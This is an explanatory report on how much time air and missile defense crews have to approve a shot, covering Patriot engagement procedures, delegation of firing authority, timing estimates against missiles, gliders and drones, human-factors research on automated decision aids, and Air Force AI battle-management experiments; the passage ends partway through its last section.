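# Decision time in missile and drone defense, and whether several people can approve a shot

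## What happens between detection and firing, and who has to agree

Air and missile defense means finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and destroying them before they reach their targets. Armies fire guided missiles from trucks, navies fire them from ships, and both keep fast-firing guns for whatever gets through. At least 89 militaries have such systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A ballistic missile burns its motor for a short time and then coasts along an arc, whereas a cruise missile flies on wings under power, often low, and a drone may be no faster than a car. In each case somebody has to decide whether to shoot, and whether several people can each have a say depends on how much time remains after the automated steps are finished.

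Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system, is a useful example because much about its crews and accidents is public. Eighteen countries own or have ordered it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A battery has one radar, a control station on a truck, generators and usually six to eight launchers.

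### From the first echo to the check after the shot

The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense divides an engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Suppose a short-range ballistic missile is heading for an air base that a Patriot battery protects.

The radar scans its sector until it detects an echo that might be a threat. The computer in the control station uses further echoes to build a track, which is a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. Classification then determines the type of object, such as a ballistic missile, cruise missile or aircraft, and discrimination separates real targets from decoys.

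Identification means working out whose object it is. This is often the easier part for a ballistic missile, since few friendly objects fly that way, but it is hard for aircraft. The usual tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder, so crews fall back on its position, altitude, heading and timing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017; a newer edition came out in April 2023), the doctrine common to the American services, calls this procedural identification and acknowledges that it carries a higher risk of hitting friendly forces. Patriot and ships with the Aegis combat system can also assign identities automatically. That saves work and time in a crowded sky, but the Joint Chiefs warn that it can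 lead to fire on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy aircraft by labeling it friendly.

Next, the computer predicts where and when the missile will come down and picks a launcher to intercept it. Planners have already worked out a keep-out altitude, the lowest height above the base at which an interception still prevents the damage. An interception below that height may destroy the missile but fail to save the base, so the interceptor must reach the missile before it descends that far.

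After the decision to fire, the process is mostly automated, as the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter from an older manual, describes it. The control station sends a launch command over fiber-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the interceptor and opens a two-way data link with it, and the computer on the ground steers it toward the target until the interceptor's own seeker finds the target. Older interceptors explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 has to hit it directly.

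Finally, the crew checks whether the target is still coming. If time allows, they can fire, look at the result and fire again, which the Army calls shoot-look-shoot. If time is short, they can launch two or more interceptors at the start and accept that some may be wasted. Getting consent for the first shot may therefore leave too little time for a second.

The decision-time budget is the time left for human judgment. It equals the time to the last useful intercept minus the time needed for detection, tracking, computer processing and the interceptor's flight. Depending on the attack, that leaves minutes, a few seconds or nothing.

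### The people involved

The control station is the only crewed part of a Patriot battery. CSIS describes two consoles and two to four seats. The tactical control officer approves targets and confirms that the shot fits the rules of engagement, the orders on when the crew may use force. The tactical control assistant launches the missile, and a third operator handles communications with headquarters and the other batteries. The U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted specialty that fills the assistant's seat, describes the same division between authorizing and launching.

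The battalion's command post is one level up, in a second truck with two more consoles, for a tactical director and an assistant. A panel between them shows the status of every battery in the battalion, so they can coordinate which battery shoots at which target. On a warship, the equivalent is the combat information center. Above the battalion are the brigade, then a regional or sector air defense commander, then the area air defense commander, who runs air defense for the whole theater. The joint force commander is at the top and commands all the forces in the theater.

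Each of these people may need to talk to the next while the missile is in the air. In the older U.S. Army chapter, brigade and battalion generally share three dedicated circuits for the air battle. The first carries data between computers, the second is a voice line the two tactical directors use to settle identifications, and the third is used by their assistants for engagements.

### Identifying a target and ordering the shot are separate powers

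In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff separate three authorities. Identification authority is the power to label a track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The area air defense commander sets identification policy and normally delegates the work to the tactical level, provided people there can do it in real time. Commit authority is the power to order preparations, such as sending a fighter to meet an aircraft or telling a battery to track and target it. Engagement authority is the power to order a defensive weapon to fire at a particular target. An officer with only commit authority needs further permission before anyone shoots. Even where one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs treat the engagement decision as a separate act.

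Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally passes it to the area air defense commander. That commander may pass it on to a region or sector. Authority over the interceptors that defend the American homeland against long-range missiles is separate and originates with the President.

Doctrine differs on how far down authority should be delegated. The U.S. Army manual calls for "the lowest level possible." In a heavy air battle, for example, the leader of a single Avenger team, the crew of a vehicle with short-range missiles, may hold it. The Joint Chiefs describe a commander who delegates commit authority as a conflict goes on but keeps engagement authority at the top, so that a junior headquarters does not escalate the war by accident. Both positions are reasonable, because delegating authority reduces the risk of firing too late, while keeping it at the top reduces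 the risk of a mistake with consequences far beyond one battery.

Local defense tends to leave firing decisions to the local commander. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases*, an air base commander with the right delegation may defend the base independently of the wider system. The Department of Defense's fact sheet on defense against drones, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, says the department deliberately left out detailed engagement criteria to give commanders flexibility. Under Army doctrine, a commander who delegates the authority to fire remains responsible for how the subordinate uses it.

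### Consent before the launch, or a veto

In the steps described so far, the crew decides each shot by hand, but Patriot can also fire without a person's decision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the shot but fires only if a person approves, so that person is said to be "in the loop." In automatic mode, it fires on its own unless a person watching stops it, and that person is said to be "on the loop."

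If the operator is confused, distracted or still on the radio to battalion, nothing is launched in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires. A veto can also come after launch, because a Patriot operator can abort the interceptor in flight. Someone on the loop may therefore use part of the flight time to think, although aborting wastes a missile, while someone in the loop must decide before launch.

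Hawley doubts that people make good use of the chance to step in. In his experience, they are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and intervening when it is wrong, and he regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automatic in practice. Bode and Watts reach a similar view in a study of 28 air defense systems, which traces how the operator's job has shifted from active control to passive supervision. Their agreement with Hawley carries some weight because they argue for new international law on autonomous weapons, while he does not oppose highly automated defenses.

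Pre-authorization is permission, given before an attack, to fire at any target that meets stated conditions. A crew with this permission can still launch every missile by hand, so it is different from automatic mode, though people often confuse the two. A common form is the weapons control status, a standing order (hold, tight or free) that sets which targets crews may fire at without asking. Senior commanders still give their approval, but they approve a class of targets before seeing any of them.

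### Why anyone wants more than one approver

A lone operator can misread a display, panic, or fire without authority, and shooting down an airliner cannot be undone. A second person may catch the mistake. A superior may know things the crew does not, such as that a friendly aircraft is returning off its route, or that one shot could start a war in the current crisis.

Defenders resist approval requirements because a shot that comes too late cannot stop the attack. The clearest example in Hawley dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific approval from the Air Force controller. Hawley judged that engagements of short-range ballistic missiles are often too brief for this to be practical, and that the order effectively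 removed Patriot from combat. This expert judgment went untested because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. He added in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

Much of the argument over approval suffers from treating "several people" as one thing. There are at least three arrangements:

- Two people act together on one shot, as the officer and the assistant do in the Patriot station.
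- In an approval chain, approvers act one after another, each waiting for the one before: battery, battalion, sector, theater.
- A quorum is a rule that a set number of people must approve before an action can go ahead. In its general form it is a vote of m out of n, as when any two of a company's three directors can sign a large payment.

They fail in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that each approver wrongly accepts one bad shot in ten and wrongly refuses one good shot in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. The probabilities are then as follows.

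| Arrangement | Bad shots that go ahead | Good shots lost to refusals | When approval is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% | When that person decides |
| Two people, both must agree | 1% | 19% | When the slower one decides |
| Chain of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | After three decisions in a row, plus the calls between them |
| Any two of three, voting at once | 2.8% | 2.8% | When the second "yes" arrives |

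Requiring several people to all agree prevents some bad shots but also blocks some good ones, even before counting the delay. A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single person does. But these numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each person judges independently. People in one station look at the same track, and their superiors often see a copy of it over the data link. If the radar shows a missile that does not exist, as happened in one of the 2003 shootdowns, three people can mistake it for a real one as easily as one person can.

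The Patriot pair also gives less protection than the second row suggests. Two people act, but only the officer is responsible for approving the target, and the assistant carries out the order. This arrangement is quick and makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it does much less to prevent an honest mistake.

Weapon crews mostly use the pair, where both people must agree, and the chain, where people decide one after another. American doctrine places each engagement decision with a designated commander, who can delegate it but does not put it to a vote. The formal m-of-n vote is useful mainly for comparison. Among people of equal speed who see the track at the same moment, the second "yes" out of three tends to come sooner than both out of two, and much sooner than three decisions in a row. If there is too little time for a two-of-three vote, a pair of independent judges will seldom finish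 either, and a chain of three is even less likely to.

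## Calculating the time available against missiles and drones

The decision-time budget is a subtraction, so a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate it. Take a target that flies straight at the defender at a steady speed. Let D be the distance at which the radar first sees it, K the distance at which the interceptor must hit it at the latest, v the target's speed, u the interceptor's average speed and c the time needed for tracking and processing. Then

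budget = (D − K)/v − c − K/u

The first term is the time from detection to the last useful intercept. The attacker chooses the speed v and can shrink the distance D by flying low. The defender can improve the other terms with better radars, computers and interceptors. If the result is below zero, the interceptor arrives too late even if people take no time to decide.

### A ship and a low-flying missile

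Suppose a warship's radar sits 15 meters above the water and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 5 meters. All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. By a standard approximation, the radar horizon in kilometers is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in meters. In this example, it is 4.12 × (√15 + √5), or about 25.2 km.

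The crew must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship so that the wreckage does not reach it. The interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the computer needs 5 seconds.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fly from 25.2 km to 5 km | 67 s | 22 s |
| Minus computer time | 5 s | 5 s |
| Minus interceptor flight over 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Budget | about 57 s | about 12 s |

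The faster missile has three times the speed but leaves only about a fifth of the time, because the two deductions stay the same.

These speeds are realistic. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, lists missile speeds and ranges from open sources. Its figures work out to about 270 m/s for the Russian Kalibr cruise missile and 1,030 m/s for the Moskit. In the ship example, the Kalibr would leave about 65 seconds and the Moskit about 9.

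Raising the radar adds far more time in this case than using a faster interceptor or computer. Doubling the interceptor's speed saves less than 3 seconds, and doubling the computer's speed saves 2.5. From an aircraft at 9,000 meters, the radar horizon for the same missile is about 400 km away. That gives more than 20 minutes against the slower missile if the radar is powerful enough and the ship can use the aircraft's tracking data.

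### What a delay costs

The last chance to fire a second shot comes before the total time available runs out. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, one shot per missile lets 20% of the missiles through. If the crew can see a miss and fire again, the second shot stops 80% of the missiles that survived the first, and only 4% get through. In a raid of 25 missiles, one would get through on average instead of five.

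In the ship example, the crew must launch the second interceptor by the time the slower missile is 6.7 km away. If the crew needs 5 seconds to recognize a miss, the first interceptor must reach the missile at least 8.2 km out, so the crew must launch it by the time the missile is 10.9 km away. Against a single target, a crew that decides at any point within about 43 seconds has time for both shots and lets through 4% of such missiles. A crew that takes between 43 and 57 seconds has time for only one shot and lets through 20%, and a crew that takes longer lets through all of them.

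The crew never has time to fire at the faster missile, check the result and fire again, because the first interceptor would have to launch when the missile was 29 km away, beyond the radar horizon. The crew can still fire two interceptors at the start, but that uses two per target, compared with an average of 1.2 when a crew waits to see the first result.

The fall to 4% also depends on the two shots failing for unrelated reasons. If half of all misses come from something that would also defeat the second interceptor, such as jamming, about 12% get through, which is still fewer than with one shot.

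### Short-range ballistic missiles

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of class slides at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists flight times of 6 to 7 minutes for the Iraqi Al Hussein missile and 3 to 4 minutes for the Al Samoud. For the Patriot, the slides allot 20 seconds to detection, 10 to 60 seconds to the crew's checks and identification, and 20 seconds to choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor. These numbers are rough but useful, since public figures for the separate steps are scarce.

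The earlier someone sees the launch, the more of the missile's flight the crew can use. Jones and colleagues put the Patriot radar's detection range at 100 km, the PAC-3 interceptor's range at 20 km, and the interceptor's speed at about 1,400 m/s. Suppose the incoming missile travels at 1,200 m/s and the crew wants to hit it 20 km away. The interceptor then flies for about 14 seconds and hits the missile about 17 seconds before it would have landed.

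If satellites or other radars report the launch immediately, subtracting those 31 seconds and Bertuccelli's 40 seconds for the machine steps from a flight of 3 to 7 minutes leaves roughly 2 to 6 minutes. If the battery has to rely on its own radar, the missile takes only 67 seconds to fly from 100 km to 20 km, and the time budget is about 12 seconds. If the missile flies at 1,500 m/s, no time is left. An early warning therefore gives the crew minutes more, provided that it reaches them and they trust it.

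### Intercontinental missiles

The time available to stop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) depends on where in its flight the defender tries to hit it, and ranges from almost none to more than any other ballistic missile allows. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an ICBM launched from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. Its engines burn for 3 to 5 minutes (the boost phase). The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the midcourse phase) and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

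The midcourse phase leaves time for discussion. Tracking the warhead and sorting it from the objects around it might take 5 minutes, for example. An interceptor travelling 2,500 km at 4.5 km/s, the range and speed that Jones and colleagues list for the Navy's SM-3, needs another 9 minutes. That leaves 6 to 16 minutes, although a second attempt over the same distance would use most or all of it. Decoys are the harder problem in this phase. They may travel with the warhead, and more time for discussion does not help unless the sensors can tell them apart.

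The boost phase is attractive for interception because the burning rocket is bright and has not yet released its warhead or decoys. The American Physical Society calculates that, to protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor must hit North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of launch and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 within about 145. Before it can sensibly fire, the defender must detect the rocket and estimate its course, which takes about 65 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile and 45 for the solid-fuel one.

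This leaves 195 seconds for an interceptor to reach the Hwasong-15 and 100 seconds to reach the Hwasong-18. Safe launching positions are typically 500 km or more from the point of intercept. Even if a 5 km/s interceptor reached full speed instantly, it would need 100 seconds to cover 500 km, leaving no time to decide whether to fire at the Hwasong-18. In the society's model, for launches toward Boston from a site in north-central North Korea, no interceptor based at a safe position on land, at sea or in the air could reach the Hwasong-18 in time, even if it fired automatically. An interceptor could reach the Hwasong-15 from a strip of sea off the Korean coast, but only if nobody paused to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, which cites the society's study, also gives the defense about 100 to 200 seconds.

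### The price of thirty seconds

The American Physical Society's study is unusually useful because it calculates how decision time limits where interceptors can be stationed. It defines decision time as any extra time, after the first estimate of the trajectory, for checking whether the object is an ICBM, whether somebody is faking a launch, and whether the defense is working. This is close to the budget as defined here. Thirty seconds of decision time would cut about 120 km for the Hwasong-15, and 135 km for the Hwasong-18, from the radius within which a 5 km/s interceptor can be stationed.

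Interceptors in orbit don't need a safe base, but each one is over the right part of the Earth for only a small part of its orbit, so the defender needs a great many. For a single Hwasong-15, the society estimates at least 400 interceptors with automatic firing and 500 with 30 seconds to decide. The same 30 seconds would raise the number from 1,600 to 3,600 for a single Hwasong-18, and from 16,000 to 36,000 for ten launched together.

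A 30-second delay greatly reduces the area an interceptor can cover, because its reach grows with its flight time and the area grows roughly with the square of its reach. The orbital estimates leave out northern cities, which allows an intercept of the Hwasong-18 as late as 165 seconds after launch. An interceptor released 45 seconds after launch therefore has 120 seconds to fly. If the decision takes 30 of those seconds, the interceptor's reach falls by a quarter and the area it covers by nearly half. The loss is even larger because the interceptor spends part of its flight accelerating.

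The newer estimates mostly differ over how soon an interceptor could leave. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, examine Golden Dome, the contested American plan for national missile defense that includes interceptors in orbit. They subtract a "release time" from the missile's burn time to get the time available for an intercept. Release time runs from the enemy launch to the interceptor's departure and includes any human decision. They test three values:

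- 45 seconds comes from a 2003 study by the American Physical Society, which assumed that clouds hide a solid-fuel rocket for 30 seconds and that working out its course takes another 15.
- 30 seconds comes from a 2003 argument by the physicist Gregory Canavan that better satellite sensors would speed this up.
- 15 seconds assumes a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command, with in effect no time for a decision.

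The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, did not state the release time it used in May 2026, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own modeling that it was about 15 seconds. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the office estimated that engaging ten ICBMs would require 7,800 satellites, less than half the American Physical Society's 16,000. If the society's interceptors left 30 seconds earlier, the same rule about areas would reduce its number to roughly 10,000. This makes the inference plausible, though the two studies may also assume different missiles and interceptors. Stein and colleagues warn that a system this fast might fire at a peaceful space launch.

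In the conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) is more pessimistic about identification time, expecting that a defender would usually need at least 30 seconds after the 45-second mark to establish that a rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. A missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after boosting for 150 seconds, so a 30-second wait would leave 75 seconds for the interceptor's whole flight. Lamb estimates that the defense would need 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuel missile and 40,000 for ten. He chaired the American Physical Society's study, so his figures are an update to that work rather than an independent check on it.

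Better sensors could recover some of this time, but the attacker can cancel the gain by using a missile that burns faster. Stein and colleagues cite an old suggestion by the physicist Richard Garwin that a solid-fuel ICBM could finish burning in 100 seconds. An interceptor released 45 seconds after launch would then have 55 seconds to fly, or 25 seconds if checking took another 30.

### Hypersonic gliders

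A hypersonic glider is launched on a rocket, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It may be no faster than a ballistic warhead, but it flies much lower, so a radar on the ground detects it later. By the horizon formula, a radar 15 meters up could detect a warhead at an altitude of 300 km from about 2,300 km away, but a glider at 40 km from only about 840 km. At 3.4 km/s, the speed Jones and colleagues give for the Chinese DF-17, those distances allow 11 minutes and 4 minutes of warning.

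The radar's limited power may further reduce the time available. Jones and colleagues give the radar on Aegis ships a detection range of 310 km, which a DF-17 would cover in about 90 seconds. If the ship's interceptor averages 1,200 m/s, the crew plans to hit the glider 30 km out and the computer again needs 5 seconds, the crew has about 50 seconds to decide. If they have to hit it 100 km out, such as to protect another ship, the interceptor's flight alone takes 83 seconds, and even an immediate decision would come 27 seconds too late.

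These seconds are less useful if the incoming missile can maneuver. A coasting warhead follows a path that a computer can predict from its position and speed, so the crew knows early where it is going. A glider can turn, and if it accelerates sideways at 1 g, it will be about 3 km off its predicted path after 25 seconds and 34 km off after 83. The ground station can correct the interceptor's course in flight, but only as far as the interceptor's fuel and agility allow. The crew may also not know for some time which ship or base is the target, and until they do, it is hard to decide whether to shoot.

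In *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, Golden Dome director Guetlein (2026) described the same combination of speed and maneuver as a challenge to American sensors but gave no timings. The estimates above assume the glider flies straight at full speed. A real glider slows down as it descends, which would lengthen the time available somewhat, but turns would make part of that time unusable.

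### Drones, and the threats side by side

A single drone is the easy case. Jones and colleagues list the Iranian Shahed-129's speed as just under 50 m/s and the range of the Army's Sentinel radar as 75 km. A large drone detected at that range and flying at that speed would be more than 25 minutes away. Small drones are harder to detect. If the crew first sees one at 5 km and has to hit it at least 1 km out, the drone takes about 80 seconds to cover the 4 km between at the same speed. Subtracting 5 seconds of computer time and about 1 second of interceptor flight leaves about 74 seconds for the decision.

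The table combines sourced inputs with the illustrative ones given above, and the results are good to an order of magnitude at best.

| Attack | Main assumptions | Time left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM in boost phase, solid fuel | Ready to fire at 45 s, last useful hit at 145 s (American Physical Society) | None |
| ICBM in boost phase, liquid fuel | Ready to fire at 65 s, last useful hit at 260 s (American Physical Society) | Little or none, depending on the city under attack |
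| ICBM in midcourse | 20 to 30 min of coasting, 5 min of tracking, 9 min of interceptor flight | 6 to 16 min |
| Short-range ballistic missile, launch reported at once | Flight of 3 to 7 min (Bertuccelli) | 2 to 6 min |
| Short-range ballistic missile, battery's own radar only | Seen at 100 km, 1,200 m/s | About 12 s |
| Hypersonic glider | Seen at 310 km, 3.4 km/s (Jones and colleagues), hit 30 km out | About 50 s |
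| Low cruise missile, 300 m/s | Seen at 25 km, hit 5 km out | About 57 s |
| Low cruise missile, 900 m/s | Same | About 12 s |
| One small drone | Seen at 5 km, 50 m/s, hit 1 km out | About 74 s |

Whether there is time to consult depends on how far away the defender detects the weapon, as well as on its speed. An ICBM warhead in midcourse is far faster than any cruise missile but leaves far more time, because the defender sees it from much farther away.

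### Many targets at once

Every row of the table assumes one target. If 40 drones arrive together at 50 m/s and the crew first sees them at 5 km, they are 100 seconds away. A single operator handling them in turn has 2.5 seconds for each, before subtracting the time computers and interceptors take.

More people help only if they work on different targets. Four operators who divide the drones among themselves have 10 seconds for each. If a rule makes them decide in pairs, there are two pairs, and each drone gets 5 seconds. Three people who all vote on every drone are back to 2.5 seconds, the same as one operator alone. In general,

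seconds per target = total seconds × number of people / (number of targets × number of people who must examine each one)

A quorum therefore adds more delay in a raid than against a single target. Against one drone, three people can look at the screen at the same time, and the only delay is the wait for the slower voters. Against 40, the time two of them spend confirming a colleague's judgment is time they can't spend on other drones. The same problem arises with fewer but faster weapons. Four of the 900 m/s missiles in the ship example would leave one decision-maker about 3 seconds per missile.

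A commander could approve fire on the whole group in one decision and have the full 100 seconds to make it. That works if no friendly aircraft are flying among the drones, but nobody will have judged the targets individually.

### A model of the whole sequence

Simple subtraction treats everything before the shot as a single block of computer time. Jones and colleagues divided an engagement into 17 steps that require a decision, from collecting sensor data through classifying the target and choosing a weapon to authorizing another shot. They wanted to know how many of these steps a computer would have to take over as the available time got shorter.

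The researchers simulated three main cases. In the slowest, an early-warning radar detects a Chinese WZ-8 drone 58.65 minutes before it arrives, and people make every decision. In the middle case, a DF-21D missile is 9.72 minutes away, and people share the work with computers. In the fastest, a DF-17 glider is 1.51 minutes from an Aegis ship, and the computer does everything. The researchers ran each case 1,000 times, usually varying the length of each step by up to 10% either way.

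| Time to impact | Who decides | Runs in which the defense finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 58.65 min | People, at all 17 steps | 100% |
| 9.72 min | Mixed, with people keeping the riskier decisions | 0% |
| 9.72 min | Mixed, with more automation at six steps | 100% |
| 1.51 min | Computer, at all 17 steps | 83.5% |

The middle case is the most relevant to approval. The team first decided how much to automate each step based on how much harm a mistake could do. So a person checked whether friendly forces were nearby and chose the attack, picking from options the computer offered. These decisions took so long that in all 1,000 runs the missile landed while the defense was still choosing how to attack it. The team reached 100% success only by giving the computer a larger part in six steps, including those two and the authorization of a second shot.

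The result is suggestive, but it does not establish that people are too slow in reality, because nobody measured them. For the slowest case, the team divided 58.65 minutes by 17 and gave each human decision 3.45 minutes. Because some steps run in parallel, the sequence was bound to finish in less than 58.65 minutes. For the fastest case, they likewise divided 1.51 minutes by 17, which gave the computer about 5 seconds per step. Their finding that automation must save about 97% of the time to beat the glider mostly follows from the ratio between 1.51 and 58.65 minutes.

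Other assumptions favor the defense. The model assumes that a single threat flies straight at constant speed, the radar always detects it, and every shot destroys it. The weapon fires within 1 second of the order, and the model does not appear to allow any time for the interceptor to reach the target. In the glider example above, the interceptor's flight took 25 of the 90 seconds. The middle case is also inconsistent, because its 9.72 minutes fits a flight of 2,000 km at the listed speed, but the team's table gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000 km.

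The model's structure is more useful than its percentages. When steps happen in sequence, a delay in one leaves less time for the others, and an additional approver adds a step. The outcome in most of this section's cases depends on whether that step takes 3 seconds or 3 minutes. The team listed the timing of human decisions first among its topics for future work.

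## How long one person, two people or a group take to decide

Jones and colleagues only assumed how long people take to decide. The most specific figure so far for a real weapon is Bertuccelli's 10 to 60 seconds for a Patriot crew's checks and identification. Experiments are more informative about what speeds people up, what makes them miss things, and how much a second person helps.

### Attention, consent and trust in the machine

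Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 people a targeting exercise in which they chose which friendly unit should fire at which enemy. They worked either alone or with a computer that organized the information or recommended a choice, and the computer was right either 60% or 80% of the time. People decided faster with reliable help than alone. But when the computer that was right 80% of the time made a mistake, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organized the information. A recommendation saves time because people don't repeat the work themselves, which also means they may miss a mistake.

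*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it caught 97% of those events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments were always correct. The students lacked a missile crew's training, but they also had far less reason to hurry.

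Researchers have tested consent and veto less. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, had 12 people each control one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft that were searching for targets. The participants flew by hand, approved the computer's proposals (consent), or let it act unless they stopped it (veto). The computer was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the others. Approving proposals led to clearly better performance than either alternative. That supports semi-automatic mode where time allows, although the study was small and the participants were in no danger. The study doesn't show what happens when a person has no time to approve, which is the main argument for automatic mode.

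The time available also shrinks if nobody notices the target. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals. Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they were supposed to press a key. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. Modern consoles sound alarms, so a Patriot crew would not miss a quarter of incoming missiles for this reason, but it could miss an event that sets off no alarm, as in the first part of Skitka's experiment.

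### Navy teams under stress

The U.S. Navy's research program on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) came closer to real air defense. The Navy began it after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris also trace it to the attack on the frigate Stark, whose crew did not stop the missiles that hit their ship.

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the pilot sessions, in which ten teams worked at six stations that simulated the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. Each team dealt with three scenarios in the Persian Gulf, where a ship may have 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft on its displays at once. One or more unidentified contacts approached and ignored warnings. The researchers deliberately left the contacts' intent unclear, and the scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away.

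Expert observers tallied 148 errors. The most common, with 33 cases, was losing the overall picture of what was happening. Teams failed to act on 21 messages from their own members and failed 11 times to inform higher authority. Together, these communication failures made up more than a fifth of the errors. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one. The tally doesn't show what share of messages failed, and most presumably got through. Hutchins and Kowalski also attributed a few kinds of error to the unfamiliar laboratory equipment. Still, an approval chain depends on the kind of message that these teams sometimes lost or garbled.

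*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports the program's main experiment with a new display. The experiment tested whether the display helped the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center. The display showed each track's history, the range of its weapons and the actions due at each distance. Eight experienced teams each ran two scenarios with the display and two without, for 32 runs in all.

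With the display, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, and they more often took defensive action on time against imminent threats. By the end, teams did about equally well with and without it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The display did not change how often teams warned an aircraft or pointed a fire-control radar at it. The researchers scored whether teams acted by set times, so the result is evidence of earlier decisions but doesn't show how many seconds to allow in the time budget.

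The team's recordings also help explain what takes up the time. About 40% of the talk was between the captain and the tactical action officer, and another 35% was between that officer and the rest of the team. Roughly a fifth of all messages clarified something, such as where a track was or which aircraft somebody meant. People forgot track numbers or confused similar ones, like 7003 and 7033, and some remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. The display reduced the exchange of basic data, which suggests that part of the delay in a group comes from people asking for facts that a better screen would show them.

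Experienced officers rarely weighed a list of options. In an earlier analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, 87% of the information exchanged to assess a situation involved matching the situation to something familiar, and 94% of the choices of action came from recognizing which tactic fit the rules of engagement. Recognition is fast, so a trained person may need only seconds. But some officers kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later, and if that assessment is wrong, a colleague who hears it may start with the same mistake.

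Rules can delay a response even when people decide quickly. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes training scenarios in which crews had to verify that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. In the Persian Gulf, a potentially hostile aircraft can often fire at the ship before leaving that airspace. Less experienced students often mishandled these cases. Faster approvers would not have helped much, because the rule delayed the warning.

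### What the Air Force's AI experiments timed

More recent American experiments give times in minutes and seconds, but for a different job. In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas, software companies and military programmers build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. In three sprints in 2025, crews worked on problems with and without the tools.

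An Air Force experiment tested software for deciding whether an object should become a target. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that a mixed American and Canadian staff was seven times as fast with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. The staff always worked without AI first and then used it in a similar scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

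The second sprint tested the choice of weapons for known targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the times for this sprint, as given by Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series. The third sprint posed problems that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article by the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that hosts the tests, reports the figures for that sprint, as given by Henley.

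| Sprint | People without AI | AI tools | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 min | 10 plans in about 8 s | "On par" officially, but some AI plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3, planning across several kinds of forces | About 19 min | Under 1 min | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best tool |

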